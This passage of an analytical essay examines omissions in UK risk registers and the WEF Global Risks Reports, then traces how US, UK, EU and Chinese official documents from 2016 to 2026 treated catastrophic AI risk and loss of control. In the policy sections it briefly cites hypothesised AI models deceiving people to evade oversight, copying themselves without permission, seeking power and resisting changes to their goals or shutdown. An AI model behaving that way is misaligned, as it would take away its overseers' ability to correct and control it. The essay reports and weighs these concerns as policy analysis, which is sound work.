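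The committee was also surprised that Beddington had not been directly involved in the classified assessment and had had little to do with the search for emerging risks. The MPs recommended that officials not sign off the assessment until the chief scientific adviser was satisfied with its treatment of every risk that needed scientific judgement. They also asked for an independent scientific committee to review it, and Miller said the government had agreed to set one up.

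Beddington later said the adviser's role was "really very minor" when he started but had improved dramatically by the time he left in 2013. His successor, Sir Mark Walport, co-signed the foreword to the 2016 assessment, which still had no scenario for a pandemic like Covid-19. The chief scientist's involvement was therefore not enough to prevent a serious omission.

The evidence on solar storms was about as good as the evidence on ash. In 1859 the Carrington event disrupted telegraph systems around the world, and in 1989 another storm cut off Quebec's power for about nine hours. Beddington and the committee started work on the subject at almost the same time, and the committee heard that space weather would probably appear in the 2011 assessment. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending for Parliament, says space weather has been on the register since 2011. In 2025 the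 government put the chance of a severe event within five years at 5–25%.

Officials had therefore omitted two serious dangers for which there was good evidence, and only one of them struck before the list was corrected. If a great solar storm had hit Britain in 2010 and the volcano had stayed quiet, MPs would have asked why officials had ignored the storms of 1859 and 1989, and few people would remember that ash had been missing too. The comparison is imperfect because the ash cloud may have hurried the addition of solar storms to the list. Beddington said he had started to "make fusses" as emergencies occurred, and the committee examined both dangers in one inquiry.

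Some omitted dangers happen without causing regret. Nine days after the committee published its report, an earthquake and tsunami in Japan led to the accident at the Fukushima nuclear power station. The register did not cover the accident because it was an overseas risk. The government's scientific advisers calculated that even in a reasonable worst case the radiation would not justify evacuating British citizens or moving the embassy from Tokyo. Beddington thought this advice had been right, and Miller called the British response proportionate. An omission usually becomes notorious only if the danger happens and the government handles it badly.

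### Adding risks after they strike

Officials added volcanic ash to the register after a disaster, but they added solar storms without one. The 2026 register also offers mixed evidence on whether they mostly wait for a danger to strike before adding it. The UK government's guide to the register describes seven new entries and links two of them to past events. One is "digital resilience failure", which draws on the IT outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. The other is a cyber-attack on water infrastructure, which follows reported attacks on the water sector.

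The guide names no triggering event for the other five, which are a cyber-attack on data infrastructure, other disruption to it, interference in democracy, disruption to the criminal justice system, and accidental damage to the gas transmission network. Defence Online (2026) links the democracy entry to protective measures the government had announced the week before. Two out of seven is probably a minimum, since officials may have had events in mind that they did not mention. Officials also revise existing entries after disasters abroad, as they did with the one on power outages after the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

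Counting the additions between public editions would give the wrong answer. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, noted in its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) that the list more than doubled in 2023, largely through entries that officials had previously kept in the classified version.

Walport told the Lords committee that governments are generally much better at managing the last emergency than the next one. He had dealt with floods at the start of his time in office, and found it hard to persuade people to invest against droughts as well. It can be reasonable to add a danger to a risk assessment after it strikes, because an event is evidence that such events happen. But officials learned from the 2010 eruption how badly Britain would cope with one, and little about how often Icelandic volcanoes erupt, which geologists already knew.

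An omission should therefore be weaker evidence about a danger that has never struck than about one that struck recently. Suppose assessors would detect 90% of serious dangers with a recent precedent but only 40% of those without one, and the other values are the same as in the original likelihood-ratio example. An omission would then lower a 10% belief in a serious danger to about 3.2% if the danger had a recent precedent, but only to about 7.6% if it did not.

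### Comparing the lists with what happened

Real numbers for the four boxes would be better than invented ones, but nobody appears to have published a systematic check of the UK register against later events. The closest thing is a study of the Global Risks Reports, published since 2006 by the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting. These reports are a private body's surveys of expert opinion, not official assessments, but they have a long record.

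Szymanski, Lin and colleagues (2013), in *Failure dynamics of the global risk network*, studied the 50 risks in the 2013 report. More than 1,000 experts had rated how likely each risk was to happen in the next ten years, from 1 to 5. The researchers searched news, academic articles and Wikipedia to decide whether each risk was under way in each month from 2000 to 2012, for a total of 7,800 data points. They converted the ratings to probabilities on a simple linear scale, where 1 meant no chance, 3 meant 50% and 5 meant certainty.

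The record was about 24 million times as probable under the experts' ratings as under a model that treated every risk as equally likely. A more flexible way of converting the ratings into probabilities hardly improved the fit, and Szymanski and his colleagues concluded that the ratings were "excellent estimates". Their model fitted the record better still when they allowed one risk to set off another.

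This supports the experts less than it seems to. They gave their ratings for the 2013 report after living through most of the events in the record. Someone who has just seen a financial crisis will probably rate financial crises as likely, so the study may mostly show that experts remember the recent past. The researchers also had to judge for themselves when something as vague as "global governance failure" was under way. And because they looked only at listed risks, they had numbers for at most two of the four boxes and could not draw any conclusions about omissions.

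A better test would compare the 2013 ratings with events after 2013, but the Forum kept changing its list. *Evolution of the Global Risk Network Mean-Field Stability Point* (2017) reports that the Forum dropped around 20 risks or merged them into others between 2013 and 2017. It also renamed some risks and split others, such as "Unmanageable inflation or deflation", which became two separate risks.

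The Forum and its partners have looked back at the reports, but mostly at their successes. The World Economic Forum's *How have global risks evolved?* (2015) points out that the 2007 edition ranked a collapse in asset prices among the top five risks for both likelihood and impact. That warning was sound, and clearer than anything the IMF said at the time. The article, by a writer for Zurich Insurance, which helps produce the reports, also acknowledges a false alarm, since a sharp slowdown in China was a top risk from 2007 to 2010 but did not happen to the degree feared. Zurich's video *What the Global Risks Report got right?* (2024) covers three "prescient warnings" because, as its title indicates, it is only about successes.

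Misses do appear in the reports themselves. Armed conflict involving states, which includes civil wars as well as wars between countries, was the top current risk in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025), chosen by 23% of respondents. Two years earlier, the experts had not seen it as a leading risk for the following two years. The report's 20-year review covers how the rankings moved, but not whether the risks happened. Some of the movement suggests that experts follow events. Asset bubbles ranked high during and just after the financial crisis, then fell sharply as the economy recovered.

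Plausible explanations for such movements are easy to find afterwards. Armed conflict involving states rose from 24th to 7th place in 2010–2011, and the World Economic Forum suggests that the start of the Syrian civil war in March 2011 contributed. If the 2011 edition came out in January, as usual, the experts had answered before the war began.

Broad categories also make it hard to say what counts as a success. Knutson (2020) observed in *The World Economic Forum on Pandemic Alert* that every Global Risks Report up to 2020 included infectious disease among its threats. The edition of 15 January 2020, however, did not mention Covid-19. A generous scorer would call this a hit, but a strict one would ask whether the reports had described anything on the scale of Covid-19.

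The UK register would be easier to score because it has probability bands and fixed periods. If 30 entries each have a 5–25% chance of happening within five years, the expected number that happen is between 1.5 and 7.5. Vague entries, such as the new one on digital outages, would still be hard to score. According to Infosecurity Magazine, that entry's likelihood runs from 1% to more than 25%. Events milder than the listed scenario would be hard to score too. An influenza pandemic reached Britain in 2009, but it killed fewer than 1% as many people as the worst case that officials had announced.

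### False alarms and long lists

That worst case was 65,000 deaths. The Department of Health gave the figure to journalists when 30 people had died of swine flu, and newspapers reported it at once. The final toll was just over 450, and Miller said many people were left feeling that the government had exaggerated. The Commons committee thought officials should talk more about the most probable scenario, because people take a reasonable worst case to be what is likely to happen.

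The low toll doesn't show that the estimate was wrong. If a pandemic has a 5% chance of being as bad as the worst case, 19 out of 20 pandemics will be milder. Miller accepted that ministers could not have withheld the figure. But people who feel misled by one warning may ignore the next, which is a drawback of listing and publicising dangers that usually turn out to be mild.

Preparation also costs money. Suppose that preparing for any danger in the four-box example costs £1 million and saves £10 million if the danger happens. Preparing for the 100 listed dangers costs £100 million and saves £200 million. Preparing for the 1,000 omitted ones costs £1 billion and saves £50 million, so the five regretted omissions would not justify listing everything. They would if preparing for a danger that happens saved more than 200 times its cost, as it might for a very large catastrophe.

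Officials who want to avoid another embarrassment may lengthen the list anyway. If they added 500 of the omitted dangers and caught four of the five that were going to happen, 24 of the 600 listed dangers would happen. That is 4% instead of 20%, so a planner would learn much less from seeing a danger on the list.

The House of Lords committee complained that the classified assessment was already too long to be useful. One reply is that people need a broad list to choose from. The UK government argued in an early edition of the register that, because so many kinds of emergency seem possible, planners benefit from comparing them on a similar basis before deciding which to plan for. Preparing for the consequences that many emergencies share also reduces the extra work each new entry requires.

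The two former chief scientific advisers suggested ways to cover more dangers without producing an unmanageable document. Walport wanted officials to describe several scenarios within each risk, from a small threat to a very large one. Beddington wanted a separate list of unlikely, high-impact events, such as an asteroid strike, or part of Tenerife falling into the sea and sending a tsunami towards the United States. His office had begun an ad hoc one.

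It is hard to tell whether long lists dilute attention, because a place on the list has never guaranteed money. Beddington thought a review of past spending would find little correlation between a risk's position on the matrix and the resources the government had applied to it. Walport gave the example of the health service, which is busy treating disease and has little incentive to pay for protection against something that may never happen.

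The National Audit Office found in March 2026 that the government had paid for better space weather forecasting since 2011, and that the Met Office, the national weather service, had built a capability that other countries respect. It also found that responsibilities were still unclear and that officials had done little to test their response plans. Listing space weather as a risk has brought the country some benefit even though no great storm has come, but an inquiry into omissions would not count that benefit.

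## AI catastrophe in official documents, 2016 to 2022

AI catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control. MPs could check official judgements about volcanic ash against events, but nobody can do that for AI catastrophe because nothing like it has happened. A reader can still look at what officials wrote about the danger and what job they were doing when they wrote it. White House officials considered the risk in 2016 and decided that it should hardly affect policy.

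### The White House judgement

The Obama administration published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October 2016. The report was meant to survey the state of AI, its uses and the policy questions AI raised. The subcommittee that produced it had members from 20 departments and agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency. The White House also held a series of public workshops, including one on safety and control, and received 161 written responses.

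The danger was therefore in scope, and officials described it plainly. A sufficiently intelligent AI might design a better one, which might design a better one still, until machines far surpassed human intelligence. Humans could end up "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". Officials called this a dystopian vision and concluded that such concerns should have "little impact on current policy". Because they considered the danger and stated their judgement, readers do not need to infer their view from silence.

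Officials gave two main reasons, one of which was timing. They thought general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, was at least decades away. In a covering letter, the president's science adviser, John Holdren, and the chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called it "very unlikely" within 20 years. Officials saw a "broad chasm" between general AI and the narrow systems of 2016, and decades of attempts to reach general AI by extending narrow systems had made little progress. They also pointed to a long history of over-optimism. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years.

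The other reason was that the right policies would be "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. The best way to prepare for speculative long-term risks was to work on existing security, privacy and safety problems and to fund research on longer-term capabilities.

Someone could accept the second reason and still think the danger is grave, because that reason concerns what to do, not how probable the danger is. But it holds only while there is plenty of time. Suppose a government is considering a rule requiring developers to prove they can shut a system down before releasing it. The rule would waste money if the fears are groundless but could be vital if they are not, so the best policy does depend on who is right. The government can put off that choice with little harm if it expects general AI in 40 years, but not if it expects it in five.

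The argument therefore depends mostly on the forecast, which was less certain than it sounded. The same officials cited a survey of AI researchers in which half thought human-level AI at least 50% likely by 2040. Those researchers would hardly have called it very unlikely by 2036. The survey may have leaned towards enthusiasts, since some respondents had been attending conferences on general AI. But officials also noted that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead had rarely been more accurate than a coin flip. They used this record to question the optimists' forecasts, but it is an equally good reason to doubt their own confident 20-year forecast.

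Even if the forecast was right, "very unlikely" could still have meant a serious risk. Suppose it meant a 5% chance of general AI within 20 years, and that general AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe over the 20 years would then be 0.5%, or an average of 1 in 4,000 a year, 25 times the threshold British officials use for the NSRA. Most of that chance would come late in the 20 years, though, after the period that any British register covers.

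The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to keep highly advanced AI safe, was among the groups most worried about AI, but it did not read the judgement as a dismissal. It had sent the White House a submission, and its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the result "very promising" because officials had acknowledged the debate and recommended long-term research.

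### What became of the forecast

The 20 years run until October 2036, so the forecast could still be right. But the National Science and Technology Council also listed three signs that general AI might be approaching, based on what researchers had told officials, and two of them have largely appeared.

One sign was a single method that could do work that had previously needed several. Transformers, a broad type of neural network, now handle text, images, sound and computer code. Another was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned in one task to others. The officials' example was a model that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly pick up Chinese-to-French translation or writing poetry in Russian. Today's language models do all of these without separate training for each. The remaining sign was success at broad, loosely defined tasks, such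 as a robot cleaning a house as well as a person does. Software has made a lot of progress on such tasks, while household robots have improved more slowly.

Researchers have also brought their forecasts forward. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. The heads of several leading AI companies now expect something like general AI within a few years, although they have a commercial interest in sounding confident.

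British politicians still disagree about how soon advanced AI might arrive. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, one peer feared that only about five years might be left to protect humanity from superintelligence (Hansard, 2026). Less than a month later, Lord Ranger told the House that most experts expected general AI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all", though Hansard (2026) records no source for this. Even his dates are only 14 to 19 years away, and "at least decades" is no longer a good description of the range of expert opinion.

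People who cite the 2016 judgement today as evidence that government experts looked at the danger and dismissed it are relying on a conclusion whose main support has weakened. Officials seem to have foreseen this possibility. They recommended that a federal subcommittee monitor the milestones, update the list as knowledge advanced and report regularly to senior leaders.

### The Commons committee

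The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee happened to publish *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) on the same day as the White House document. The committee had asked for evidence on jobs and skills, economic opportunities, research funding, and social, legal and ethical issues. The last category was broad enough to include catastrophe, and the committee said it wanted to examine harmful consequences that might need to be prevented.

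The MPs said little about catastrophe, however. They noted that experts disagreed about when general AI might arrive and whether it was possible at all. They quoted Stephen Hawking and other scientists, who had warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever", but did not assess the warning. Their pages on safety and control are about how to check that a system works as intended, which is hard if it keeps learning after its release. They mentioned that Google DeepMind was working with Oxford academics on a "kill switch", code that would let people interrupt an AI system without it learning to prevent the interruption.

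The committee had heard about the larger danger. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) lists a joint submission from four organisations that study existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. One of them, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also sent a witness, Owen Cotton-Barratt. The MPs cited him on the opacity of Go-playing software, medical privacy and Britain's strength in this kind of research.

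The MPs thought that some of the more transformational effects of AI might be decades away and that it was too soon for sector-wide regulation. They recommended a standing commission on AI, whose work would include advising on any regulation needed to limit the technology's progress. Their interim chair, Tania Mathias, said in the press notice, Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the robots in *Star Wars*.

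The MPs said they started the inquiry because they had asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy and it had been unable to produce one. If no department could summarise the evidence on AI in general, it is unlikely that one had proposed including an AI catastrophe in the NSRA.

### A sentence that the European Parliament cut

The European Parliament's first draft mentioned the danger, but members removed the mention. The Parliament's task was to recommend new rules of civil law, mainly on who should pay when a robot causes damage. Mady Delvaux, the member in charge of the text, told Weng in *A European perspective on robot law* that military robots were outside the scope of that task.

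Delvaux's May 2016 draft for the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), warned about AI that surpassed human intelligence. The committee's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), finished in January 2017, omitted that warning. The full Parliament adopted the shorter wording in February as *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017).

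| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Adopted text, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| When AI could surpass human intellect | "Within the space of a few decades" | "In the long-term" |
| What could follow | Humanity might lose control of its creation and its ability "to ensure the survival of the species" | Nothing stated |
| Human control | No demand among the general principles | Humans should have control over intelligent machines at all times |
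| Research | Short-term checks on real risks and opportunities | Research into possible long-term risks and opportunities |

The last two rows suggest that members still took the danger seriously, since they added a demand for human control and a call for research into long-term risks, although the first two rows alone would suggest otherwise. Members may have wanted to keep the concern and drop the dramatic language, or they may have thought that extinction had no place in a text about liability. The new wording includes no reason for the change.

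*European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (Nevejans, 2016), a study that the legal committee commissioned, gave grounds both for keeping the draft's point about the need to keep control of AI and for softening it. Nevejans supported the point and called it "worth reiterating", but also warned that Western fear of robots could hold back the industry, and advised against the term "smart robot" partly for that reason.

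Anyone can find this cut because the Parliament publishes its drafts. British officials do not publish drafts of the National Risk Register, so if they made a similar cut, outsiders could not detect it from the final text.

### The Lords committee and the debate outside government

In June 2017 the House of Lords appointed a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to consider the "economic, ethical and social implications" of AI (*AI in the UK*, 2018). Its main message, according to the UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), was that Britain could lead the world if it put ethics at the centre of AI's development. The last of the five principles the committee proposed for a national code was that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

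The committee's members knew about the more extreme fears. In *AI*, an article for the Society for Computers and Law, the committee's chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, described the context of the inquiry by quoting Elon Musk, who had called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Hawking, who had said that full AI could end the human race. He also mentioned optimists such as the former Microsoft technologist Nathan Myhrvold. The committee's emphasis on ethics, jobs and growth was natural given its remit, so it is weak evidence of how likely members thought a catastrophe was.

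Arguments for taking the risk of AI catastrophe seriously were easy to find between 2016 and 2022. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine much cleverer than people would probably resist attempts to change its goals. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers, and the median respondent put a 5% chance on human-level AI having an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century. Many specialists disagreed. Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, compared the worry in 2015 to a fear of overpopulation on Mars. Officials could reasonably have sided with Ng, but they had published arguments on both sides to consider.

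### The British registers and the National AI Strategy

The British government published risk registers in September 2017 and December 2020. Neither had an entry for AI in its list of risks. The nearest heading in both was cyber-attacks, which covers what people do with computers but not what an AI system might do outside anyone's control.

The classified assessment looked no more than five years ahead, which explains much of the omission. An official who agreed with the White House that general AI was decades away would have had no credible scenario to offer within that period. The omission should therefore hardly have lowered anyone's belief in the danger.

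Parliament had access to expertise, though the officials who compiled the list may not have. The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning held a session on risks from technology, and its witnesses included Simon Beard of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

The UK government published its *National AI Strategy* in 2021, nine months after the 2020 register. The *National AI Strategy* was a ten-year plan to make Britain an "AI superpower", and most of it is about skills, investment, data and regulation. Near the end, however, the government said that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", where "non-aligned" means pursuing goals that conflict with human ones.

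Ministers also promised to set up teams within six months to scan for medium- and long-term developments in AI safety. Over a year or more, they would work with defence and security officials and leading researchers to learn what the public sector could do to "mitigate catastrophic risks". The Office for AI, a government unit, would coordinate the assessment of long-term risks across departments.

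These are modest commitments, and it is easy to say that one takes a risk seriously. The UK government gave no probability, described no scenario and was still planning to find out what it could do. But someone who noticed in December 2020 that AI was missing from the register, and concluded that the government did not regard it as a serious danger, would have been contradicted by the government within a year. Ministers might have changed their minds in the meantime, but it is more likely that the two documents had different purposes, since the register helped local planners prepare for emergencies in the near future and the later document set policy for a decade.

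### The American commission and the 2022 Act

In 2018 the US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise on how AI could meet the country's security and defence needs. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners warned that America was not prepared to compete in the AI era and concentrated on the rivalry with China.

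The 2021 Final Report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that AI could help someone engineer a deadlier pathogen, and that autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict that nobody intended. It recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only people could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. But it had no chapter on the possibility that people would lose control of a system more capable than themselves.

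This omission is more informative than the one in the British registers. The subject fell within national security, the commission was not limited to a two-year horizon, and its members included senior technologists from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. One of them, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, had set up a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008, when he was president of the main American association of AI researchers. The commissioners almost certainly thought of the danger. They may have considered it remote, as the White House had in 2016, or thought that discussing it would distract Congress from China. Members from companies that sold AI also had a reason not to dwell on it.

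The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. It defined a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide. Its examples were severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe changes to the climate, and accidental or deliberate threats from emerging technologies. AI was not listed by name, but it plainly counts as an emerging technology, and the assessment that followed in 2024 covered it.

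The Act made the secretary of homeland security responsible for the report to Congress, in coordination with the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency. They had to consult other departments and provide expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. They also had to explain what limited their ability to assess each threat, so readers would learn about gaps in the evidence.

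| | British NSRA under the 2019 rules | American assessment under the 2022 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 2 years | 30 years |
| Minimum likelihood | About 1 in 100,000 in the next year | None; the list had to include very unlikely threats |
| Minimum harm | Considerable harm and a major challenge to respond to | Significant harm to human civilisation |
| Next edition | After two or three years | After ten years |

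British rules would have excluded a danger that officials expected to arise in 20 years, while American rules would have required them to include it. If the assessors had followed the law, leaving AI out of an assessment under the Act would therefore have been fairly strong evidence that they did not think AI could plausibly cause a global catastrophe.

The schedule is the weak point. Congress wanted the first report within a year and another every ten years after that. A ten-year interval suits asteroids and supervolcanoes, whose likelihood hardly changes in that time. For AI, the government would be relying into the 2030s on estimates from the early 2020s, although the researchers' forecasts had moved by 13 years from one annual survey to the next.

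## AI catastrophe in official documents, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023, days before hosting the first international summit on AI safety, the UK government published a discussion paper on frontier AI, its name for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. In one of the paper's two annexes, officials wrote that they could not rule out an existential threat from AI, but the list of the most significant risks in the other did not include loss of control.

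### Two annexes to one paper

The Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023 for the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. The report found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future AI could threaten human existence if its goals were wrong, people misused it or developers controlled it badly. Many experts thought this highly unlikely, because a system would have to outpace safeguards, gain control of critical systems and avoid shutdown.

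The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* names six risks: cyber-attacks, new digital vulnerabilities, loss of trust in information, political influence, insecure use, and instructions for making weapons. The closest it comes to loss of control is a prediction of unanticipated risks, some of them arising from the unpredictability of AI systems.

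| | Annex A | Annex B |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks from future frontier AI | Risks to safety and security from generative AI |
| Horizon | Scenarios to 2030 | 2025 |
| Evidence | Published research and experts | The same, plus intelligence assessments |
| Left out on purpose | Detail on present-day harms | Military uses and anything after 2025 |
| Existential threat | Could not rule it out | Not mentioned |

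Officials said they limited Annex B to the key risks and a short horizon because the technology was moving fast and experts could not agree on how to measure it. Ministers had given much the same reason in 2022 for looking only two years ahead at malicious risks in the NSRA.

Official documents usually differ in several ways at once, but these came from the same government in the same month, covered the same technology, and differed mainly in scope. Someone who read only Annex B should have learned almost nothing about existential risk from its omission. With the illustrative values used earlier for detection, publication and minor dangers, and a 5% chance that such a risk was in scope, the omission would lower a 10% belief in the risk only to about 9.7%.

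Annex A does not make clear what probability "highly unlikely" refers to. The probability yardstick in Annex B defines the phrase as 10–20%, but the experts probably meant something much smaller. Officials offered the phrase as reassurance, and a chance of at least one in ten of an existential threat would not be reassuring. In ordinary speech, "highly unlikely" could mean 1 in 50 or 1 in 10,000.

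The British officials also dropped the assumption that general AI was decades away, which had been the main basis for the White House's judgement in 2016. They thought focusing on general AI might not be productive, because a model could be dangerous without matching people at everything. The experts they consulted gave dates for general AI ranging from 2025 to 2070, or said it would never arrive, and several at leading laboratories thought some form of it was possible within five to ten years. The officials warned that many of those who predicted it would come soon had a commercial interest in it.

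In 2016 American officials thought the right policies were almost the same whether or not fears of AI catastrophe were justified. British officials later made a weaker argument, that work on today's risks was likely to be good preparation for "some future risks".

They also described five scenarios for AI in 2030 so that policymakers could test proposals against different futures. The government published further AI scenarios to 2030 in June 2026.

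### What the 2023 register left out

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* came out in August 2023, less than three months before the annexes. None of its 89 entries is an AI scenario. In a short passage on chronic risks, officials wrote that AI had implications for both chronic and acute risks, and gave two examples: an increase in harmful misinformation and disinformation and, if the country handled AI badly, a loss of economic competitiveness. The BBC's *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK* presented these examples as the register's warning about AI, which gave its readers no reason to think that officials were considering anything worse from AI.

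The 89 entries came from a classified assessment that officials finished in autumn 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The lack of an AI entry in August 2023 therefore mostly reflects what departments thought worth proposing before most people had used a chatbot.

The passage on chronic risks was newer, since it mentions the coming summit. By then the government had heard about existential threats from AI. On 24 May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Downing Street listed existential threats among the risks they discussed. Six days later hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

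Officials may have thought that extinction did not belong in a handbook for emergency planners. That is a fair editorial choice, but it means the two examples were not a ranking of the risks. In a speech that October, Sunak told the public that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that nobody need lose sleep over it yet.

### Bletchley and the later summits

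The AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They said this harm could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

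Every signatory had to accept the declaration's text, and negotiators usually cut anything that anyone objects to. The word "catastrophic" stayed in, which is good evidence that no major government found the idea absurd. But the declaration contains no probability, and a government could have signed it while thinking the chance of catastrophe was one in a million.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU were more specific. Their statement, which China did not sign, described severe risks from models that might evade human oversight by deceiving people or by copying themselves without permission.

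The third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, had a different focus. The French hosts called it the AI Action Summit, and around 60 countries signed a statement mainly about inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain and the United States declined to sign. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The same week, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

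Models had become more capable between the Bletchley and Paris summits, and no government had published research showing that the danger had shrunk. The hosts had changed, and so had their aims for the meeting. Readers would be wrong to infer from the Paris statement that governments had reassessed catastrophic risk and found less of it.

### The United States

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It defined a class of powerful models by the serious risks they could pose, such as helping amateurs make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyber-attacks, or evading human control through deception. Companies had to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and share the results of their safety tests.

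This was a legal definition, not an estimate of likelihood. Officials had to decide only that the danger was plausible enough to justify asking for information, which is much less burdensome than a ban. Such a definition is therefore weaker evidence of seriousness than an entry on a list with a likelihood threshold.

President Donald Trump revoked the order, including its mention of models evading control, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he ordered officials to find and remove policies that stood in the way of American leadership in AI. The administration objected to the burden on companies and did not present evidence that models could not evade control. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House acknowledged that developers poorly understand how frontier systems work internally, and it still recommended funding research on controlling them. It also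 wanted the government to test leading models for national security risks.

In October 2024, between the order and its revocation, the research organisation RAND published the assessment that Congress had required in the 2022 Act. RAND analysts wrote it for the Department of Homeland Security, and it came out about ten months late. The assessment covered the kinds of threat that Congress had named, with AI as the emerging technology.

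RAND's analysts treated AI largely as something that could make other catastrophes more likely, for example by helping to start a war or a pandemic. They also considered that it could destabilise institutions and, in an extreme case, leave people without power over their own future. Asteroid risk is far easier to estimate, because astronomers can count asteroids and geologists can date old craters, while there is no record of past AI catastrophes.

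A more recent official American report, *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), is much narrower. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, found that attackers were beginning to use AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) for several stages of an attack with minimal human input. In October 2023, Annex B had judged it unlikely that AI would fully automate hacking by 2025. The GAO's findings show how far the technology had moved in that direction, but they do not refute the judgement, since people still chose the targets. The auditors were examining cyber-attacks, so the report is not evidence of what they think about loss of control.

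DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, reported a survey that asked directly about the risk of losing control of AI. Dozens of serving and former American officials put it at 10% or higher. Nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department. The headline gives a count, not a share, so it shows that the view exists inside the American government but not how common it is. The government has published no such figure, and anyone relying on official reports alone would not have known that any of these officials held this view.

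### Europe and China

The European Union went furthest in turning the concern into law. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had rules for particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, but none for general-purpose models. The final Act, which came into force in August 2024, added separate duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

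One recital in the EU AI Act (recitals are the explanatory passages before the legal text) mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. It also mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase from the Bletchley Declaration.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, governments and campaign groups. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess four risks every time: loss of control, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines loss of control as people becoming unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A developer that signs must analyse how the risk could arise from its model, decide in advance what level is acceptable, and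 hold back or change the model if the risk exceeds that level.

The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it obeys the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act does not apply to systems that governments use solely for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion comes from the limits of the EU's legal powers and is not evidence that military AI is safe.

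China's main document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee on cybersecurity issued in September 2024 and revised a year later. In the first version, the committee listed the risk that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. The passage is brief, and most of the framework deals with problems such as biased data, illegal content and leaks of information. The 2025 version has more on loss of control.

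The Chinese framework matters as evidence because it came from a government with a different political system and a commercial rivalry with the United States, which would be unlikely to adopt a danger that American companies had invented to impress their regulators. But Chinese officials had some exposure to the Western debate. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, and several of its leading computer scientists had issued joint warnings with Western colleagues.

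### The International AI Safety Reports

The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, the scientific assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio. In the first full edition, published in January 2025, 96 experts reviewed the research on general-purpose AI. They broadly agreed that existing systems could not cause a loss of control. They recorded three opinions about future systems: that loss of control was implausible, that it was likely, and that it was of modest likelihood but deserved attention because it would be so severe.

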